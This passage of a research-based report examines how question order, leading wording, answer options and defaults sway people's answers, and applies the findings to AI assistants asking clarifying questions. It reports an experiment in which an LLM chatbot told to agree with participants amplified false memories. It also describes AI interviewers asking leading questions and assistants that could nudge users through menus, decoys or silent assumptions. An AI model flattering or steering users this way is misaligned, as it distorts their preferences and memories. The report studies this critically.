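Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and report the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a Communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in, 73% did. The earlier question seems to have made people think about fair treatment. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%.

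The direction of such effects is hard to predict. Schuman and Presser also asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes, but only 48% did when it followed a question about abortion where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Perhaps not wanting more children seemed a weaker reason when compared with a serious defect.

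Neither question in these pairs is leading on its own, so an assistant could word every question neutrally and still influence the user through their order. For example, it could ask how tiring the year has been just before asking what kind of holiday the user would like. Checking each question separately would not reveal this.

### The pull towards yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Schuman and Presser tested it by giving half of a sample the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and the other half the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and about 57% with the second. Since the halves were alike, those percentages should add up to no more than 100, but they add up to 117, so at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. In a 1999 review of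 many such comparisons, Jon Krosnick put the typical effect at about ten percentage points.

Some people agree out of politeness, and some defer to a questioner who seems to know more. It also takes less effort to think of reasons for a statement than to go on and look for reasons against it. All of this could apply when an assistant reads its summary back to a user and asks whether it has understood.

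In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 people to three versions of a survey about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. In one version, a chatbot sorted each free-text answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. Averaged over the five questions, respondents said yes to about 95% of the chatbot's suggestions. Three human coders sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question and agreed with the chatbot's suggestion about 75% of the time.

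The gap was five points when the chatbot judged whether someone's view of the economy was positive or negative, and 32 points when it identified their news source. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, whereas coders thought it fitted 10% to 40% of answers.

Barari and colleagues read this as acquiescence, and it probably is in part. But coders have only the text, so a respondent who types "the local one" can rightly confirm a station that no coder could have identified. A cleaner test would have the chatbot deliberately suggest a wrong category to a few randomly chosen respondents and count how many accept it.

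Overall, the distortion was small. The share of people in each category was close to the shares in the other versions of the survey, and respondents who rejected a suggestion usually chose a similar category, such as inflation rather than jobs. That is reassuring for a pollster, whose errors can cancel out across 1,800 people, but an assistant acts on one user's yes, so its errors can't cancel out in the same way.

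A yes to a leading question is useful but unreliable evidence of what a user wants. Suppose half of all users want somewhere quiet, and the assistant asks "So you'd like somewhere quiet?" Everyone who wants quiet says yes, and so do three in ten of the rest. Then 65% of users say yes (50% plus 15%), and 77% of those users want quiet (50 out of 65). A yes therefore raises the probability that a user wants quiet from 50% to 77%, but if the assistant records each yes as settled, it will be wrong about nearly a quarter of the people who agreed.

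### Whether firm opinions protect people

Krosnick and Schuman found in 1988 that most kinds of wording effect shifted people with firm views about as much as everyone else. They used 27 split-ballot experiments in which people had also rated how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were. The clear exception was adding a middle answer, which mostly attracted people with weak views.

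Ten years later, Howard Lavine and colleagues obtained a different result for question order. They combined several measures of attitude strength into one score and found that earlier questions swayed people with weak attitudes much more than people with strong ones. A single rating may be too crude to show this, because many people will say that crime is very important to them without having a settled view on the particular statement they are asked about.

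Holleman's account of "forbid" and "allow" offers another reason for the mixed results, because it separates how extreme a view is from how firmly someone holds it. Someone who badly wants the speeches stopped will say yes to forbidding them and no to allowing them, while someone who mildly dislikes them will say no to both, even if entirely certain of that dislike. The wording effect arises when people have to turn their opinion into a yes or a no, so being certain of the opinion doesn't prevent it.

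If that is right, an assistant can't make a leading question safe by asking "Are you sure?", because the user may be sure of something other than what the assistant thinks they mean.

### When the questioner approves

A questioner's approval is harder to study with surveys, because a printed questionnaire doesn't react to answers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) compared questioners that reacted with ones that didn't. Their 200 participants watched a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of a shop robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

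One group answered on a survey form, and another answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot that didn't comment on their answers. The last group used a chatbot running on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. All four groups took the memory test immediately and again a week later. The table gives the share of the five key items on which participants reported the false detail.

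| | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Approving chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions distorted memory by themselves, and asking them in a chat window made no reliable difference. The effect was nearly ten points larger with the approving chatbot than with the scripted one, a difference that was just statistically significant. But when someone wrongly confirmed the detail about the car, the approving chatbot told them they were correct and added that the camera had probably caught footage of the robbers' vehicle. This repeated the false detail and elaborated on it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of repetition. A week later, the gap between the approving chatbot group and the control group had shrunk from about 26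 points to 16, because the control group's memories had got worse.

Chan and colleagues studied memory, and they could count errors because the video showed whether there was a car. A similar experiment on preferences would have nothing to check the answers against, because no recording exists of what a user wanted before the assistant asked. Approval may well shift preferences too, but this experiment didn't test that.

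The follow-up work has continued to focus on memory. In 2025 several members of the same team had 180 people read articles and then either read summaries of them or discuss them with a chatbot. False details in the summaries misled some people, and a chatbot that slipped false details into the discussion misled more. Separate research examines how interviews by an AI affect people's attitudes afterwards.

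### Framing inside a chatbot conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, adapted the older framing experiments to a chat. Their framing study had 548 participants after exclusions. Each chatted with a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which first asked about their preferences in an everyday area such as music and then gave them a choice. One choice was a version of the disease problem. Another was about restaurants, with the distance given in miles or minutes. The last was between public transport and a car for a ten-mile trip, with or without a note about environmental sustainability.

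The opening conversation came in two versions. In the simple one, people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. In the demanding one, the bot described musicians' fees and ratings relative to those of earlier musicians, and people had to remember the details and compare the musicians.

Pilli and Nallur measure the effect with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. A change from 50% to 60% gives an h of 0.2, and a change from 50% to about 83% gives 0.73. After the simple conversation, the framing effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 for all three choices, and none was distinguishable from chance. After the demanding conversation, the effect was 0.73 for the disease problem and 0.57 for transport, both statistically significant, and 0.14 for the restaurants.

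Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental effort makes people more open to some frames, as earlier laboratory work had suggested. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Each group had only about 45 people, too few to detect a small effect, so the simple conversation may well have produced framing effects that the study missed. The small groups also make the comparison between conversations uncertain. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the two disease results about 7% of the time, and as large as the one between the two transport results about 25% of the time.

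The transport case isn't pure framing either, because one group got a reason that the other didn't. Like the ferry question, it both gives information and suggests an answer. The practical worry for assistants is that a string of tiring clarifying questions might make users more easily swayed by the wording of the last one, and these results make that a reasonable hypothesis.

### Counting leading questions

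The cleanness rating, which Cairns-Lee and colleagues describe, sorts everything an interviewer says into six categories, so that researchers can count how often interviewers lead. Researchers have started applying it to AI. A classically clean question combines the interviewee's own words with one of a fixed set of stock questions. A clean repeat accurately repeats the interviewee's words. A contextually clean question introduces the topic of the interview or follows the logic of what the person has said. Mildly leading and strongly leading questions are separate categories, and both bring in content, assumptions or judgements. The sixth category covers encouraging noises and remarks about the interview itself.

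Whether a question is rated mildly or strongly leading depends partly on the reply. It counts as strongly leading if the interviewee follows the lead so closely that a rater doubts whether the answer is their own. This makes the rating sensitive to harm, but raters can't easily tell compliance from honest agreement. In the anger transcript, the interviewer asks whether the young woman cools off by telling herself she will get away, and she says yes. The raters suspect compliance, partly because she has already said that she knows how to keep her mouth shut, but she may have been telling the truth. A split ballot could show how often people say yes to such a question, but the raters have only a single transcript.

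Trained human interviewers lead a little. Cairns-Lee and colleagues cite a review in which about 90% of what specialists in this method said in interviews was clean. Raters agreed fairly well, with an average coefficient of 0.72 out of 1 according to James Lawley's *Origin and Development of the Cleanness Rating*, and experienced interviewers kept strongly leading questions below 2%. People with little training lead more. When Jan Nehyba and Petr Svojanovský compared four interviewers, the two with three days of intensive training were clean 92% and 96% of the time, while the two who had attended a four-hour workshop were clean 34% and 64% of the time. In the textbook transcript about anger, Cairns-Lee and colleagues judge three of five follow-up questions strongly leading and one mildly leading.

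Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, applied the rating to AI interviewers. Their system, also called SparkMe, uses several cooperating language models to simulate how a conversation might continue and chooses its questions based on the simulations. Seventy workers talked about AI in their jobs, half with SparkMe and half with an older system, MimiTalk. A separate language model then scored every question from 1 (strongly leading) to 3 (clean, with the clean categories merged). SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. Two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's got the lowest score. Because so few questions scored 1, the averages imply that the judge rated roughly 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's as leading to any degree.

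Those rates are lower than the human specialists', but the comparison is unreliable because practitioners of the method scored the humans and a language model scored the AI. The model's scoring also looks erratic. One of the two SparkMe questions it rated lowest asks how learning to write effective prompts has changed the way the participant works, and Anugraha and colleagues consider its guidance only mild. They also had five experts with PhDs read 20 of the transcripts and rate, out of 5, how far participants' answers had remained their own. SparkMe got 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts described MimiTalk's questions as shorter and more neutral. They preferred SparkMe for following up on answers, but said it sometimes asked wordy or heavily framed questions.

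An example from the paper shows how good follow-up can turn into leading. While planning a test interview with a simulated lawyer, SparkMe predicted that the lawyer would talk about using AI to "stress-test" assumptions. It then asked the lawyer to think of AI as a "stress test" for their own reasoning and to explain how they designed their work with it to get the most insight. The lawyer replied that they treated AI as "a deliberate stress test". The paper presents this as successful exploration. By the cleanness rating, the interviewer introduced the metaphor and presupposed the deliberate design, and the lawyer repeated both. The lawyer was also a language model, and people might push back more.

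*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler yes-or-no classification. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as the judge and marks each thing the interviewer says as leading if its phrasing suggests an expected answer, contains an assumption or otherwise steers the participant. Three experts who classified the same excerpts agreed with one another at 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict at 0.70. The judge therefore matches the experts about as well as they match one another, which leaves room for dispute over individual questions.

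Five AI interviewers, including SparkMe and MimiTalk, each interviewed 30 people on each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and AI in office work. Ivey and colleagues ran the same 15 studies with simulated participants. The average number of leading questions per interview in the simulations had a correlation of 0.98 with the average in the real interviews. All five interviewers ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the differences between them come from how their designers set them up. This suggests that developers could test for leading questions and reduce them before anyone uses the system. However, the measure counts leading questions, so an interviewer that asks more questions has more chances to lead. It also doesn't measure whether participants went along with the leading questions.

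Neither project had AI and human interviewers conduct the same interviews and be rated by the same judge, as a fair comparison would require. It is also unclear how far the rates apply to an assistant's clarifying questions. The instructions for Interview-GPT, one of the five systems, forbid it to offer "associations, suggestions, or ideas" for how someone could answer, a rule that would prevent a holiday planner from mentioning the ferries.

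## Option sets: how the answers on offer shape the answer given

Unlike Interview-GPT, many assistants suggest answers when they ask a question, usually as a list, called an option set. Survey researchers call questions with an option set "closed" and questions that people answer in their own words "open".

Assistants' closed questions tend to offer a choice between two things, a rating from 1 to 5, or a short row of buttons, like the two to four options that Claude can show. Developers ask for these formats in the prompt, the written instructions they give a model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for a model that has to find out how a user likes things explained. Under it, the model should make its questions easy by "offering discrete levels". One sample question asks how much detail the user wants, from 1 (a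 brief overview) through 3 (moderate) to 5 (very detailed). Another offers a choice of everyday language, some technical terms with explanations, or full technical terminology.

People can answer multiple-choice questions in seconds, and a program can store the answers without interpreting them. But the options affect which answer people give, and survey researchers have been measuring how since the 1940s.

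### Answers people wouldn't have thought of

Schuman and Presser asked Americans what matters most in preparing children for life. 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list of answers, but only 4.6% gave an answer that fit it when responding in their own words.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the open answers, since someone who says "common sense" may mean much the same thing as "to think for themselves". Most of it probably comes from the list, because people recognise a good answer more easily than they come up with one, and this one sounds obviously right once they see it.

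People are also less likely to mention things that aren't on the list. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from a poll after the 2008 presidential election that asked which issue had mattered most to people's vote. Some respondents heard five issues and could name another, and the rest heard no list. The economy got 58% with the list and 35% without it. Only 8% of those who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who heard no list. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about four in five people who would have named something else chose one of the five issues instead.

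The list may simply have reminded those people of the economy, and they may really have cared about it more. That is plausible for late 2008, but reminding is a less plausible explanation for the results of an experiment that Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in 1987. They asked people to name the most important problem facing the country and offered the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution as options. They also told people that they could name a different problem. Even so, 60% picked one of the four, compared with 2.4% who mentioned one of them when there was no list.

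Respondents seem to treat a list of options as a guide to the kind of answer the questioner wants, so an "Other" button is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In Barari and colleagues' chatbot survey, people rarely chose "none of the above", even where human coders thought it was the right answer.

The label on an option matters as well. In January 2002 Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half it replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose that. The narrower label probably did better because it brought a specific reason to mind, even though most people who wanted Bush to focus on terrorism could have picked "foreign policy" in the first version. Similarly, "a week walking between villages in the Dolomites" may attract people who would have passed over "a walking holiday".

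A user may well pick the beach from the holiday planner's list even if, without the list, they would have said they wanted to stay at home and sleep.

### What a scale implies is normal

People also infer from a list of amounts how much is usual. Schwarz (1988), in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. Half got a scale that started low, and the other half got one that started where the first ended.

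| Low scale | Chose it | High scale | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0% |

On the low scale, 16.2% of people reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the high scale (the sum of every row but the first).

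Most people don't keep count of how much television they watch, so they have to estimate. Schwarz argues that they assume the middle of the scale describes an average person and the ends describe unusual ones, then place themselves accordingly. Another possible explanation is that people are embarrassed to tick the most extreme box. If so, the scale should distort their answers about themselves most, whereas if they are estimating, it should distort their answers about the people they know least.

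Schwarz and a colleague tested this on American students, using one weekly scale that ended at ten hours and another that began there. The share reporting more than ten hours differed between the scales by 32 percentage points when students described their own viewing, by 37 for a close friend and by 58 for a typical undergraduate. This pattern fits students relying more on the scale when they had to guess. In a web survey of a representative sample, Toepoel, Vis and colleagues (2006, *Design of Web Questionnaires*) also found strong effects of response scales, and larger ones for questions that people had to answer by estimating than for those they could answer from memory.

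The scale also affected what people thought afterwards. The Germans with the low scale reported watching less television, yet rated it as more important in their lives. Many had ticked a box near the top and apparently concluded that they watched more than most people. People who read the answers can make the same mistake. In another of Schwarz's experiments, experienced doctors and advanced medical students were more likely to think a symptom needed attention if the patient had reported having it twice a week on a low scale than on a high one.

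An assistant that asks about a holiday budget could offer "under £500, £500 to £800, over £800" or "under £800, £800 to £1,500, over £1,500". A user who flies to the same resort every year knows what it costs and will probably give the same answer to both, but someone who has never booked a holiday abroad can only guess, and may pick the middle option in either set. The 1-to-5 scales in the prompt from Bose and colleagues raise the same problem, because 3 is labelled "moderate". A user who picks 3 may want a moderate amount of detail, or whatever most people get.

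### First on the screen, last in the ear

The 1984 General Social Survey, a large regular survey of American adults, tested whether the order of options affects answers. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. About two-thirds of the sample saw the usual order, and the rest saw it reversed. When "good manners" came first, 26% chose it, compared with 10% when it came last. Honesty fell from 66% in third place to 48% in eleventh, and "considerate of others" fell from 40% to 25% between the same positions.

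Honesty was a strong favourite and remained the most popular answer on both cards, but the order rearranged much of the ranking below it. Manners, for example, dropped from fifth to eleventh. The survey didn't assign the cards entirely at random, and people with the usual card had more schooling. That probably hid some of the effect, which was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies.

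People who read a list give the early options more thought, and many stop at the first one that seems good enough. People who hear the list read aloud have no time to consider the early options before the next one arrives, and they think longest about the last. Pew reports that people favour options near the top of the list in surveys they fill in themselves and later options in telephone surveys. By the same reasoning, users would favour the first option when an assistant shows the list on a screen and the last when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

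Many experiments have found no effect of position. Where one appears, it is mostly in long lists where several options are about equally appealing, so position is less likely to matter in a row of three buttons. Someone who dislikes beaches won't choose a beach resort because it comes first, but a user who would be happy with any of the three might.

Pew Research Center shuffles many of its answer lists for each respondent, which spreads the advantage of position evenly over a large sample, but a single user of an AI system still sees the options in one order.

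### An option nobody picks

Adding an option can also change how people choose between the others. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed this in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* using decoys, which are worse in every respect than one of the two original options but not the other.

Suppose an assistant finds two hotels. Hotel A is rated 4.5 and costs £180 a night, and Hotel B is rated 3.9 and costs £110. The assistant then adds Hotel C, which is rated 4.3 and costs £195. C is rated lower than A and costs more, so there is no reason to book it, though it is rated higher than B. Adding a decoy like C increases the share of people who choose A. Most theories of choice assumed that a new option can't increase an existing option's share, so anyone who preferred B to A should still prefer B.

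In an experiment with real goods, reported in 1992, Simonson and Tversky offered people either $6 or a good pen, and 36% took the pen. When they added a plainly worse pen, almost nobody took it, but the share who took the good one rose to 46%. Each group had only about a hundred people, so a ten-point gap could fairly easily have arisen by chance.

The decoy effect has since turned out to be fragile. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it may be restricted to displays that describe every feature with a number, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. It typically disappeared when people tasted drinks instead of reading scores for them, or when even one feature was visual, as when hotel rooms had different prices and a photograph to show their quality. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that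 only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect clearly succeeded.

The three original researchers replied that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is worse than its neighbour and don't already know which of the other options they want. Sales at an online jeweller, where buyers compare diamonds by price and graded qualities, fit this explanation. In 2020 Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner estimated that buyers there noticed a decoy only 11% to 25% of the time, but that noticing one made the better diamond about two to three times as likely to sell at any given moment.

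A table of hotel prices and ratings made by an assistant is much closer to Huber and colleagues' displays than a website full of photographs is. The assistant could also produce a decoy by accident. If its instructions call for three options and it has found only two good ones, it may add a slightly worse version of one of them as the third.

### Room for "I don't know"

In the late 1970s Schuman and Presser asked people about an agricultural trade bill so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of it. About three in ten gave an opinion anyway. When the question mentioned that they might not have an opinion, only about one in ten gave one. Converse called such opinions non-attitudes, and the simplest way to avoid collecting them is to let people say they have no view.

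Some people who have a view will also choose "no opinion" when it is offered. In 2002 Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments in which only some respondents were offered that option. It was most popular with less educated people and towards the end of long questionnaires, and offering it didn't make the remaining answers any more reliable. The researchers concluded that many people choose it to save effort.

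"I don't mind" is often a useful answer for an assistant. If a user truly doesn't care which airline they fly with, the assistant can look for the cheapest. But users may also say this because they haven't thought about the choice yet or don't understand how the options differ, and the assistant would need to treat each case differently.

The prompt from Bose and colleagues sensibly tells the model to leave a topic out of the user's profile if they say they have no strong preference, but none of its three sample questions offers that answer. In the researchers' data, a user cares about only two to four of the 15 features the system can ask about, so most questions chosen without knowing the user will concern something that doesn't matter to them. The study's simulated users were instructed to say so whenever that happened. But a real person asked to rate how much humour they want from 1 to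 5 may type 3 even if they don't care, and the profile would then record a wish for a moderate amount of humour.

Two-way choices leave even less room to express a weak preference. In the Krosnick and Schuman comparison, a middle answer mostly attracted people with weak views. If an assistant asks "beach or city?", people who would have chosen a middle answer have to pick one, and their answers look as firm as everyone else's.

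### When the model writes the menu

Survey researchers usually test their lists of answer options. Pew sometimes asks an open question first and builds the list from the most common answers. An AI assistant presents its options without testing them, and the user may be the only person who ever sees them.

Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, compared model-written menus with open questions. Fifty people in Denmark imagined they were about to meet a graphic designer and answered up to 17 questions about the look they wanted for an organisation. Some used an ordinary form and others a chatbot using GPT-4o mini. Half of the versions of each had only text boxes, and the other half also had multiple-choice questions, pairs of opposite adjectives, pictures and colours. The chatbot based its options on the person's earlier answers,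 and a button marked "Let me describe it" let people reject them all.

Participants rated the tool's dependability, which covers how predictable it is and how much they feel in control of it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the versions with options scored half a point lower than the text-only ones, and the chatbot versions scored 0.64 lower than the forms. Participants' comments may help explain why. One participant with the AI-written options found them "too closed and mechanical, especially when the options didn't quite fit". The same person praised the "Let me describe it" button but wanted a text box open from the start. Another thought it was "really nice" to get ready-made answers. Participants felt about equally well prepared for the meeting with all four versions.

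The AI-written menus produced the clearest answers, and the researchers count this as a benefit. Their measure of clarity gave the highest scores to complete sentences without significant grammatical mistakes, which a language model writes by default. If the scores covered the text of the options people picked, the menus would have scored well whether or not those options described what the client had in mind.

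Each version had only 11 to 15 users, and their projects were hypothetical. More importantly, Paludan and colleagues measured how people felt about the tool and how well their answers read. They didn't test whether the menus changed what clients asked for, though Schuman and Presser's result suggests menus would. Testing that would take a larger sample and a comparison of the two groups' requests. The designers who looked at the tool worried that clients might accept the AI's suggestions uncritically.

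People seem to like buttons, at least for reporting problems. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues had 13 eBay users try a form for commenting on the site's AI features. Most appreciated the ready-made options, and those who preferred to type agreed that buttons would get more people to respond. Most thought eight options was reasonable, though several wanted "Other" at the end.

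Small details of the form misled participants. When the options appeared as rounded buttons, most were unsure whether they could choose more than one or wrongly assumed they couldn't. Some thought a box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems not on the list. eBay staff who reviewed similar forms from other products thought an "Other" button without a text box could put people off by suggesting that the company only wanted predictable answers. Frik and colleagues also noticed that many forms had few or no options for reporting bias or harm, and expect that users report such problems less often as a result. They didn't measure this, but Pew's election question makes it plausible.

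### What a list saves, and for whom

These distortions don't make open questions better in general. People skip open questions more often than closed ones, both online and by phone, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. Open questions can also be confusing. One of the Danish participants who had only text boxes found some questions hard because they were "unsure how much freedom I had in my answers".

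An open question tests people's memory and vocabulary as well as their preferences. Someone who has never heard of a canal-boat holiday can't ask for one, and someone who wants their living room to feel a certain way may not know the name of the style. A list of options could have shown the unaided participants in the GATE study what their descriptions left out before they saw the actual articles. A Danish participant who used the form with fixed options said it "inspired" them about what was worth considering.

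So the 61.5% who chose "to think for themselves" may include many parents whom the list helped to express something they believed. The test is whether they would keep that answer after seeing a different list. A majority also chose one of Schuman and Scott's four minor problems, and it's hard to believe that most of them would have kept their answer if the list had also included the economy and crime.

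A list of options works well when it can cover nearly everything a user might want, as "aisle, window or no preference" does for a passenger's seat. An open question there would only waste the passenger's time. No list of four covers what someone could want from a week off, and an omission can carry over into later questions, because an assistant that writes each menu from the previous answer will follow "beach" with a list of beach resorts. The benefits and harms of such a list both fall mainly on users who haven't yet thought about what they want, since they most need ideas and are most likely to settle for whatever is listed. An industrial designer who tried the Danish tool recommended asking clients mostly about things they have to reflect on, and "not so much questions where they have to define the solution".

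## Defaults and assumptions: what happens when the user says nothing

Some users don't pick any of the options or don't answer the question. The assistant still has to do something next, and what it does is its default.

A default is the outcome a person gets by doing nothing, whatever anyone advises. An employer that enrols new staff in a pension unless they opt out has made saving the default. A clinic that books someone a flu vaccination without being asked hasn't made vaccination the default, because a person who ignores the appointment stays unvaccinated.

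A recommendation is advice about what to choose, while a default is what happens if the user says nothing. "I'd go for the beach. Shall I start looking?" recommends the beach, but if the user closes the window, no search happens. "I'll look at beach resorts unless you object" is a stated assumption, a default that the assistant announces. If the assistant starts looking at beach resorts without mentioning it, the default is the same but the assumption is silent. Some default is unavoidable, because if the assistant waits for an answer, the default is no holiday plan.

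### The organ-donor question

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, argue that people construct the decision to become an organ donor when asked, so the form of the question influences it. They had tested this a year earlier on 161 people, who each imagined having just moved to a new state. In one version, residents were not donors unless they signed up, and in another, they were donors unless they opted out. Participants could change either default with one mouse click. The third version had no default, so people had to choose.

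With the opt-in default, 42% agreed to be donors. With the opt-out default, 82% did, and with no default, 79%.

Most of the effect came from the opt-in default. Compared with the version that had no default, making people donors from the start raised the donation rate by only three points, which could easily be chance, while making them non-donors lowered it by 37. Most participants were apparently willing to donate, which is consistent with an older poll in which 85% of Americans said they were in favour of donation. The opt-in default left much of that willingness unrecorded.

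Real donor registers show larger gaps. At the time, 12% of Germans had opted in, while 99.98% of Austrians had not opted out. The Austrian figure includes everyone who had never thought about it, so it is weak evidence of how many Austrians wanted to be donors. Actual donations differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant services. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), treats the default as one factor among many. Families can object, for example, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to carry out transplants.

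The default therefore changed people's registered donor status far more than it changed whether their organs were donated. Families and doctors can intervene before a donation, but they have no equivalent when an AI assistant acts on its record of a user's preferences. If the assistant takes silence to mean "beach", it searches for beach resorts.

### Why people stay with a default

One explanation is that keeping the default takes no work, while changing it means reading, deciding and perhaps filling in a form. Another is implied endorsement, where people take the default as a hint about what the person who set it thinks they should do. The last is that people treat the default as something they already own, so switching feels like giving it up. The visitors in List's sports-card study who wouldn't swap the item they had just been given behaved similarly.

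Effort can't explain much of the result in the donor experiment, since changing the default took one click. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) compared the three explanations across 58 sets of results. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to suggest endorsement, make switching an effort or make the default feel like the status quo (ownership). Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement and on ownership, but not in studies that scored higher on effort.

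Effort may still matter, because few of the studies varied it much, and Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that their ratings were only rough guesses at what participants were thinking. Governments and companies do vary effort a lot. Chile, for instance, replaced a tick-box for opting out of organ donation with a requirement for a notarised statement.

All three explanations could apply to an assistant. Typing an objection to "I'll look at beach resorts" takes a little effort. A user may assume that an assistant with information on thousands of hotels has a reason for suggesting beaches, when it has only chosen a default because the user stated no preference. And once the assistant has drafted a beach itinerary, asking for a walking holiday may feel like giving something up.

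### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues analysed 58 results from 73,675 people. On average, opt-out and opt-in defaults differed by d = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no outcome. The default clearly attracted people in 46 results, had no clear effect in ten, and clearly drove people away in two. The 27 points combine the effects of two opposite defaults, so the difference between one default and a question with no default would usually be smaller.

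Averages like this can be too high because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They advise caution about that result because the studies varied so much.

The argument about publication bias became heated over nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open, such as defaults, reminders and clearer labels. In a 2022 analysis of more than 200 studies, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues found an average effect size of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that estimates how many weak results went unpublished. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each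 study.

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper fits some kinds of nudge better than others. For nudges that only provide information, the corrected average was zero, and the data were at least ten times as likely if there was no average effect than if there was one. Defaults belong to a category called decision structure, where the correction reduced the average from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when only the most precise results were used. The data fitted an effect and no effect about equally well in the first analysis, and were three times as likely if there was an effect in the second. They call the evidence for this category undecided.

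Decision structure also includes measures such as making an option easier to reach, so none of these figures is an estimate for defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* does give one, a d of 0.58 averaged over 14 effects, but the plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 1.00. Critics of nudging often quote the average effect of 1.4 percentage points in trials run by two government "nudge units", compared with 8.7 in academic journals, but that comparison left out changes of default, so it has no bearing on them.

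Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that pooling such different interventions makes the average effect meaningless, even after correcting for publication bias. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Goldstein, make a related point in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviews nine changes to the default settings in hospital ordering systems. All were followed by improvements, although several of the studies were at serious risk of bias. In one study, staff wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Doctors ordered it for 7% of patients before it became the default and for 59.4% afterwards. When the researchers switched the default back to check that it was responsible, the figure fell to 7.5%.

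That would be hard to explain as publication bias. Some defaults have very large effects, but the average effect is uncertain and a poor guide to any particular case. Neither 27 points nor 0.12 can be used to predict how many users will go along with "I'll look at beach resorts".

### Announcing an assumption

When Wen and colleagues' research agents detected a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. This seems a fair compromise, because it saves the user from answering and still lets them object.

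Announcing an assumption may not reduce its influence, however. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports research in which telling people about a nudge did not change how much it influenced them. Its influence depended instead on whether they already wanted the option it favoured. If the same holds for assistants, a user who dislikes beaches will object when told that the assistant has assumed a beach holiday, while a user with no preference will accept the assumption whether or not it is announced.

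Announcing an assumption is therefore most useful to people who already have a preference. The announcement also has to appear where they will see it. An assumption stated in the last paragraph of a long report is barely different from an unstated one, and by then the assistant has done the work.

A user who says nothing about a proposed beach holiday may want the beach or may not care, so the note "didn't object to the beach" would be accurate either way, while "prefers beach holidays" would be accurate only if the user wanted the beach.

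### When the assistant doesn't ask

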